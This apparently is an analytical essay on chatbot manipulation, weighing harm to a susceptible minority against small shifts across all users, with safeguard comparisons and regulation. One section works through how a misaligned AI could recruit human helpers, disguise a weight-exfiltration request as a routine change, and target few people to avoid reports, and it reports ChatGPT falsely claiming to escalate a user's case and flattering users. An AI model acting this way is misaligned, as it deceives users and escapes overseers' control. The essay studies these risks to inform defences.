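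Some elections are closer than that. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 votes switched from him to Al Gore would have changed the outcome. About 0.07% of the state's nearly 6 million voters, or roughly 4,200 people, would have been more than enough. But nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close, and switches in opposite directions cancel out. If all 4,200 had switched, at least 53% of them would have had to move to Gore for him to win. Even a lean that small is very unlikely to arise by chance. It would probably take a model with a political slant, because a sycophantic one mostly reinforces what its users already think.

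A small effect on everybody is a more plausible way to swing an election. The eight-week trial of covert persuasion described earlier moved support for basic income by about 1 percentage point on average. If half of the 150 million voters used a chatbot that had the same effect on their votes, 750,000 votes would switch. Votes are probably harder to move than opinions on an unfamiliar policy, and the other side might have a chatbot too. Still, an average effect that looks negligible in a trial could reverse this election, which the susceptible minority could not do.

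### People with special access

Some harms need a person in a particular job, such as someone who can change the security settings of a computer system. This formula gives a rough idea of how many suitable people a chatbot could reach:

Suitable people = flagged users × share who would carry out a costly request × share who hold the role

The table assumes that 1% of the 560,000 flagged users, or 5,600 people, would make a significant sacrifice because a chatbot asked them to. That matches the estimated share of people with radical opinions who act on them, but those people are very different from the flagged users, so the 1% is little more than a guess.

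| Share of people who hold the role | Suitable people expected | Chance that there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 56 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56 | 43% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0056 | 0.6% |

Few people have the relevant access, which gives a lot of protection, but the inputs are so uncertain that the middle row could be badly wrong. Classifier errors alone could put the true number of people with psychosis or mania anywhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million, as calculated earlier. If between 0.1% and 10% of them would comply, the expected number who are also in a role held by 1 person in 10,000 ranges from 0.02 to 12.

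The formula also assumes that susceptible people are as likely as anyone else to hold the role. They may be much less likely, because employers vet people for sensitive jobs, psychosis often makes it hard to keep working, and colleagues may notice that something is wrong. If the role were a fifth as common among them, the figure of 0.56 would fall to 0.11.

On the other hand, the people who run an AI developer's computer systems probably talk to chatbots far more than most people. Some sensitive jobs also involve night shifts, or secrets that employees can't discuss with friends. If the role were five times as common among susceptible people, the expected number would be 2.8. A security team might worry more about employees who are deeply attached to a chatbot but otherwise well than about those in a psychotic episode, because the attached employees can hold down a job and follow a plan.

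Vetting is also less effective at excluding people whose susceptibility is temporary. If a new group of users showed signs every four weeks, the expected number over a year would be 13 times as high, about 7 people instead of 0.56. But each would be suitable for only four weeks, and a manipulator would have to notice them within that time.

Requiring two people to approve an action greatly reduces the risk. If 1 person in 10,000 holds a particular role, 80,000 of 800 million users would hold it. Suppose they worked in 1,000 teams of 80, and any two members of a team could act together. The expected number of suitable pairs would be about 0.00015, compared with 0.56 suitable individuals. This calculation assumes that team members become susceptible independently. It would underestimate the risk if the same chatbot gave them all the same false picture of a situation at work.

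### Human helpers for a misaligned AI

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AI copies, each about as capable as a skilled person, that cooperate against humanity. They are vulnerable because people can shut down the servers they run on. To avoid this, they could use deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who would rent servers and buy property for them. The property would officially belong to the allies, so the authorities might not notice anything unusual. The AIs could then use it to earn money, develop weapons and recruit more people.

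In this scenario, only a few people need to help at the start, because the AIs do nearly all the work. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that even a large population of AIs may be unnecessary, since a single AI could be far more capable than any human.

An AI would still depend on people to keep its hardware running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run its own mines, factories and chip plants without any human input. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen. Until then, an AI that got rid of humanity would also get rid of the people who make its chips. But an AI wouldn't need to persuade most of these workers of anything, since they would presumably go to work as usual if somebody kept paying them.

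The access calculation suggests that ordinary helpers would be easy to find. Almost any adult with a bank account can rent a server, so nearly all of the 5,600 people in the example could do so. But they might not be very useful. If the allegations are true, Gavalas believed he was freeing an AI, but the truck he was looking for never came, and nothing he did could have helped Gemini.

An AI with money could hire healthy people. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a website where AI agents can pay people for physical tasks, such as $100 to hold up a sign in public. Its founder said it had 10,000 users within 48 hours. The Decoder suspects the site is a joke, but plenty of people already do odd jobs for clients they never meet. A misaligned AI may not need susceptible users for simple tasks.

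Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could use threats to make political leaders or the heads of AI companies cooperate. Persuading a chosen insider is very different from finding susceptible people among hundreds of millions of users. Suppose only 50 people could approve the transfer of a model's weights. With the same assumptions as before, the chance that at least one of them is both susceptible and willing to comply is about 1 in 2,900. If the AI could talk to all 50 for a year and wait for one of them to have a bad month, the chance would rise only to about 1 in 220.

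To succeed, the AI would have to influence people who are not unusually susceptible. It might offer money, make threats or, most simply, disguise the request. An engineer who would never help an AI escape might approve a software change that looks routine, so the assumption that only 1% would comply doesn't apply when people see little reason to refuse. For chosen insiders, the most relevant measurement is therefore how well an AI can deceive a competent, fairly wary person. Trials with ordinary participants provide somewhat more evidence about this than studies of psychosis, which provide little.

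### Small shifts in everyone's beliefs

The general argument for looking beyond the people at highest risk comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), he gave the example of Down's syndrome, which becomes much more likely as mothers get older. Mothers under 30 had a very low risk, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half of all cases, while mothers aged 40 and over accounted for only 13%. This is the prevention paradox described earlier, in which a measure that prevents a lot of disease may do very little for any one person.

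The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose that anger about some grievance follows a bell curve, and that only people more than four standard deviations above the average become violent. That would be about 32 people in a million, or 25,000 of 800 million users. If a chatbot made everybody angrier by 0.034 standard deviations, the average effect in the eight-week trial, about 3,900 more people would become violent. That would be a 15% increase, even though nobody's anger had changed noticeably.

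Those 3,900 people would already have been the closest to committing violence, but they would be no easier to influence than anyone else. A susceptible minority of 560,000 would produce as many violent acts only if the chatbot raised each member's chance of acting by 0.7 percentage points.

The exact numbers depend on the shape of the curve at its far end, which nobody knows. In the same example, a chatbot that calmed everybody by the same amount would prevent about 3,400 people from becoming violent. A developer could therefore prevent some extreme acts by making its model slightly more calming for all users.

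Research on misinformation is evidence that AI manipulation may also be concentrated in a small group. In *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed studies of social media and concluded that most people see little false and inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a narrow fringe who are strongly motivated to look for it. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources during the 2016 US election.

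Harm may be less concentrated than exposure, because people who seek out false stories may already believe them. If each exposure harmed the 1% less than a quarter as much as it harmed everyone else, the other 99% would suffer most of the harm with only 20% of the exposures.

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users often sought out the distortions themselves, as some people do on social media. If that is typical, sycophancy should do most of its harm to a small group, as fake news may. But people have to follow accounts that share fake news to see much of it, whereas a chatbot's built-in slant could reach anyone who asked a relevant question. Rose's argument applies better to that kind of slant.

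### One model for everyone

Human manipulators make different mistakes at different times, but everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot is exposed to the same flaws at once, as happened when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too flattering. These correlated failures make large numbers of simultaneous harms more likely, even if the average number stays the same.

Suppose that a new model has a 5% chance of a flaw that would lead 1 user in 100,000 to do something harmful. If 800 million people were spread evenly over 100 independently built models, about five of the models would have the flaw, and together they would cause around 400 harmful acts. If everyone used one model, there would be a 95% chance of no harmful acts and a 5% chance of 8,000. The average is 400 in both cases, but only the single model could produce thousands of acts at the same time. That may make little difference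 to the total number of suicides and acts of individual violence, but it could determine whether a campaign that needs thousands of people is possible.

A single model is also easier to correct than a thousand human fraudsters, because its developer can change it for every user at once. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days.

Attempts to influence many people also leave traces. If a model made an incriminating request to all 80,000 people with a role held by 1 in 10,000, it could expect 0.56 recruits. Even if only 1 in 10,000 of them reported it, there would be about eight reports, with a 0.03% chance of none. But if the model judged people well enough to approach only 800 of them and still reach half of the suitable ones, it could expect 0.28 recruits and, at the same reporting rate, would have a 92% chance of not being reported.

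Developers can also look for traces in the conversations on their servers, but this helps only if somebody notices them and acts. The Gavalas family's lawyer told O'Brien that it wasn't clear whether Google's human reviewers had seen the most alarming conversations. OpenAI did flag the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian, in June 2025 for "furtherance of violent activities". The company banned the account and considered alerting the police. Van Rootselaar got around the ban with a second account and killed eight people the following February.

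## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

Banning Van Rootselaar's account was a targeted safeguard, in which a developer looks for people at risk and treats them differently. A universal safeguard changes how the model behaves with everyone, for example by making it less sycophantic or steadier in long conversations. Even if most of the harm falls on a susceptible few, targeting helps only the people a developer can find in time.

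### Changing the model for everyone

A universal safeguard works even if nobody knows who is vulnerable. *AI Psychosis*, an April 2026 investigation by the British newspaper *The Observer*, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker who started using xAI's chatbot Grok to look for ways to earn money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time. He later stopped sleeping and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. He had ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder but had never been psychotic or manic. His family encouraged him to use his laptop because it was the only thing that kept him still. A less agreeable chatbot might have helped him even if nobody noticed he was in danger.

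The drawback is that the product changes for everyone, and some people will like it less. OpenAI tested versions of its April 2025 GPT-4o update on different groups of users. The Decoder reports that a more flattering version won because people came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. Those return visits make flattery valuable to the developer, but they don't necessarily mean that users are better off.

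A more cautious model could also annoy people by lecturing them or refusing harmless requests, such as a novelist's request for a paranoid monologue. This trade-off seems to be improving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. OpenAI chose the test prompts, so the result may not hold for every kind of user.

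A change made to a model for all users can also make it more careful with people in trouble, without a separate system to identify them. Luke Nicholls, who tested five models on a simulated delusional user, told *The Observer* that the two safest models became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing, because the extra context helped them recognise a crisis.

Universal safeguards don't protect people who are harmed by advice that is fine for almost everyone else. They also stop working when a user moves to another company's chatbot. Some changes to training also don't work, as Williams and Carroll found when they added safety examples.

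### Finding people at risk

OpenAI also uses several targeted safeguards. It moves sensitive conversations to safer models, refers people to crisis hotlines and suggests breaks during long sessions. In May 2026, it described another safeguard, called safety summaries, which helps with warning signs spread over several conversations. A model trained for the task writes short notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses the notes in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious risk.

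The summaries seem to do other users little harm. In OpenAI's tests, people had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without them. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some users may get overcautious replies because of a mistaken summary. They also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they don't protect someone who believes his chatbot is alive but isn't thinking of hurting himself or anyone else.

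Crisis hotlines have a similar gap. Research by Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, suggests that the danger often builds up in long conversations as the chatbot validates distorted thinking, with no acute crisis to trigger a referral. A break reminder might reach some of these people, but it would also interrupt a programmer working late. Users can also dismiss the reminder, or avoid it by having twenty short sessions instead of one long one.

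When a user's vulnerability is temporary, the timing of a safeguard matters. If an episode lasts four weeks and a classifier takes one week to detect it, the safeguard misses a quarter of the episode. If the user then stays flagged for a year, the developer treats them as at risk for about 49 weeks after they recover. OpenAI reduces this second problem by keeping its safety summaries for a limited time, but it hasn't specified how long.

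A classifier also can't detect what people don't write. But some people tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She died by suicide in February 2025. Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, discovered that ChatGPT had helped edit her daughter's suicide note. A safeguard in the chatbot may be the only one that can reach someone in Rottenberg's position.

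### Comparing the two strategies

In the earlier illustration with 800 million users, a chatbot led the susceptible 0.1% to commit 8,000 extra harmful acts a year, and everyone else combined to commit either about 800 or about 16,000. The table compares how many of these acts each strategy would prevent. It assumes that a universal safeguard halves the extra risk for everyone. It also assumes that a targeted safeguard removes 90% of the extra risk for the susceptible people it finds, does nothing for anyone else, and wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary users.

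| Safeguard | Acts prevented if ordinary users commit 800 | Acts prevented if ordinary users commit 16,000 | Users wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 4,400 | 12,000 | 0 |
| Targeted, finds 40% of susceptible users | 2,880 | 2,880 | 400,000 |
| Targeted, finds 80% of susceptible users | 5,760 | 5,760 | 400,000 |

If ordinary users commit 800 acts, the targeted safeguard does better than the universal change only if it finds more than 61% of susceptible users. If they commit 16,000, it can't do better even if it finds every susceptible user, for the reason Rose gave about low-risk mothers. But the universal change might be much weaker than assumed here. If it reduced risk by only a quarter, it would prevent 2,200 acts in the first case, fewer than a targeted safeguard would prevent by finding 40% of susceptible users.

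Developers can combine the two, so the more practical choice is how strongly to respond to a warning sign. In an earlier example, a classifier flagged 560,000 people, of whom only 160,000 were showing signs of psychosis or mania. Giving everyone flagged a gentler reply would do little harm, but sending the police to all of them would mean sending them to 400,000 people by mistake.

A developer can also look for bad replies instead of vulnerable users. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. A developer could act on such flags without judging whether Brooks was ill, and a false alarm would only mean that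 one reply was rewritten unnecessarily. This approach would still miss replies that are harmful only because of something the user hasn't mentioned.

### What OpenAI's figures mean

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and later that month published three kinds of evidence that the model had improved. OpenAI counts a reply as compliant if it follows the company's own guidelines for sensitive conversations.

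| Subject | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | Compliance on hard tests, before and after | Fall in failures on hard tests | Fall in undesired replies, according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

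The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns show its improvement over the August version of GPT-5. The smaller improvements in the last column therefore don't necessarily contradict the rest. All three kinds of evidence suggest that the model improved, but the size of the improvement depends on the measure.

The measured improvement also depends on the test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of replies without forbidden content rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on conversations about intent to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89.0% on requests for instructions. Failures fell by 47% and 44% on these tests, compared with 61% on the test in the table.

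OpenAI built the hard tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. As with *DelusionEval*, this makes the older models look worse than they are. It also makes the compliance rates a poor guide to everyday conversations. UnHerd applied the 91% compliance rate to more than a million suicide-related chats a week, which would imply around 100,000 bad replies a week. OpenAI had warned that the error rates were not representative of real use.

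Even expert judgement is an imperfect check. The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If we assume each rejected 30% of replies at random, they would have agreed 58% of the time. Their judgements are therefore informative, but small differences between scores don't mean much, and experts may disagree about the best reply in the hardest cases.

Real use matters most, but the 65% reduction there doesn't show how many bad replies remain, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate. Suppose the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent each had one relevant conversation per week, and 5% of these conversations went wrong before the update. That would be 60,000 bad conversations a week, and a 65% cut would leave 21,000. If the starting rate was 1%, 4,200 would remain, and if it was 20%, 84,000 would.

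The number of users has also grown by half since then. If everything else stayed the same, a 65% lower failure rate would mean only about 48% fewer failures.

An average reduction could also miss the people in most danger. Suppose 50,000 of the 60,000 bad conversations were short and the other 10,000 were with people who had been talking to ChatGPT for weeks. An update could achieve the full 65% reduction by eliminating 39,000 of the short ones, without helping anyone in the second group. OpenAI tested long conversations about suicide and self-harm separately and reported over 95% reliability, but it's unclear whether that figure is for whole conversations or single replies. If each reply had an independent 5% chance of failing, a 50-reply conversation would have a 92% chance of at least one failure.

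### What the 2026 updates add

The newer figures are harder to convert into numbers of people. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that its changes had improved safe-response performance by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in those about harming others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave 70% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

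According to its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI has made psychosis, mania and emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests. This is useful because the company now has to look for these problems before each release. The card for GPT-6 Astra reports clear gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention emerges gradually. But OpenAI cautions that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because the tests and graders change, so outsiders can see that a new model beats the previous one but can't track the failure rate over several releases.

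Astra also applies stricter rules to users known or predicted to be under 18, for example by avoiding romantic roleplay. Age is easier to define than susceptibility, but the safeguard still depends on a prediction, and it doesn't help a lonely 36-year-old man. OpenAI reports improvement in all six categories of its tests for teenagers.

An outside test was much less reassuring. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Harm found that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, or 82% when testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. Like OpenAI, the centre chose which conversations to test, so its 41% isn't the rate for real children either. Its finding that parents almost never received the promised alerts is more telling, because OpenAI introduced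 the alerts for cases like these, where a child is in obvious crisis.

### Human review and privacy

People can sometimes judge a difficult conversation better than a classifier can, but there are far too many conversations for them to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI would need about 2,700 reviewers working 35 hours a week to spend ten minutes on each of the 560,000 people flagged in a week for possible psychosis or mania. A team of 50 could review fewer than 2% of these cases, so a classifier would still have to decide which ones a human sees.

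OpenAI treats danger to others differently from danger to the user. It sends conversations about plans to harm others to a small team that can ban accounts, and it notifies the police if the risk seems imminent and credible. When it announced this system, it said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. For an adult considering suicide, the main safeguard is therefore what ChatGPT writes.

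When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report what had happened to him, it falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Someone in a crisis who is told this could wait for help that isn't coming. A developer can fix this for everyone by training the model to be accurate about what it can do.

Critics object to the monitoring itself. Techdirt argues that reasonable demands for accountability after a teenager's suicide led OpenAI to announce plans to spy on conversations and report users to the police. Dazed reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said people should have the same privacy with an AI as with a therapist. But in many places therapists may or must break confidentiality to prevent serious violence. Unlike a therapist, however, a reviewer doesn't know the person and sees only text, so may mistake a short story for a plan.

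Monitoring could also defeat its own purpose. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from her therapist might hide them from a chatbot too if she expected it to alert a stranger. It is unclear how many people would do this. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues), a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users, found a "stark disconnect" between people's concerns and their behaviour, so many may keep confiding in chatbots despite their worries.

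Even with less safety monitoring, the conversations wouldn't be private. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people already read some ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal information. How much privacy users lose also depends on the safeguard. A model can automatically change its tone without revealing anything to anyone, but a call to the police reveals a great deal.

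Reiley has proposed giving researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. This would avoid monitoring living users for research, although the conversations may contain other people's secrets. Researchers would also need to compare these conversations with those of similar users who survived.

### Whether rules protect the few

Company frameworks for dangerous capabilities mostly concern large-scale harm. Google DeepMind has an exploratory capability level for harmful manipulation, which King says covers models that people could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could cause severe harm. The company tests for it using the kind of trial Akbulut and colleagues ran, which could easily miss serious harm to one user in 10,000. The focus on misuse also leaves out a sycophantic model that nobody has told to manipulate anyone.

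OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework sets out when a model's capabilities require stronger safeguards, and focuses on harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Its newer tests for psychosis and emotional reliance partly fill the gap for susceptible users, but they measure how a model replies to someone in distress, not how well it can persuade.

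The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. It describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by "targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". That covers an attempt to swing an election or to manipulate an engineer with access to a model's weights. It doesn't obviously cover a chatbot that gradually starts reinforcing one person's delusion, although the code's separate rules on reporting serious incidents can apply to a single death.

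The EU AI Act itself is more protective of individuals. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

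But the ban covers only some kinds of vulnerability. A long-term psychotic illness may count as a disability, but a week without sleep or a recent bereavement probably doesn't fit any of the three grounds. A regulator would also have to show that a model exploited the vulnerability, which is harder if the model flatters everybody in the same way. Article 5 also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques whoever the victim is, but that ban too requires significant harm, and unintended flattery may not count as purposeful.

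California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, meaning those capable of meeting a user's social needs. Operators must have and publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

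SB 243 therefore protects people in a recognisable crisis, but offers little to an adult who is becoming deluded without mentioning suicide. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number alone won't show whether the law works, since a high count could result from good detection or many false alarms.

States can also use older consumer laws. Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of endangering children and misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. It may be easier to prove that a company misled parents than that its chatbot caused a particular death, because the court can compare what the company promised with what its product did.

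### What developers should publish

OpenAI has an expert council on wellbeing and AI, but a member told *The Observer* that the council doesn't know how the company arrived at its estimate of users with signs of psychosis or mania. To judge how well a developer protects its most susceptible users, outsiders would need these figures:

- how many different people the developer flags in a week and in a year, with the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate
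- how many harmful replies real users received before and after each change, and how many people received them
- the same failure rates for long conversations and for the 1% of flagged users who received the most harmful replies
- how many flagged people got each safeguard, how long after the first warning sign they got it, and how many of them a human reviewed
- how many ordinary users were mistakenly refused help, moved to another model or reported to the police
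- how flagged users fared over the following weeks, compared with similar users who had not yet received the safeguard during a gradual release
- results on a fixed set of tests that stays the same for several models, with grades from clinicians outside the company
- how many of the serious cases that came to light through families, doctors or courts the developer had already flagged
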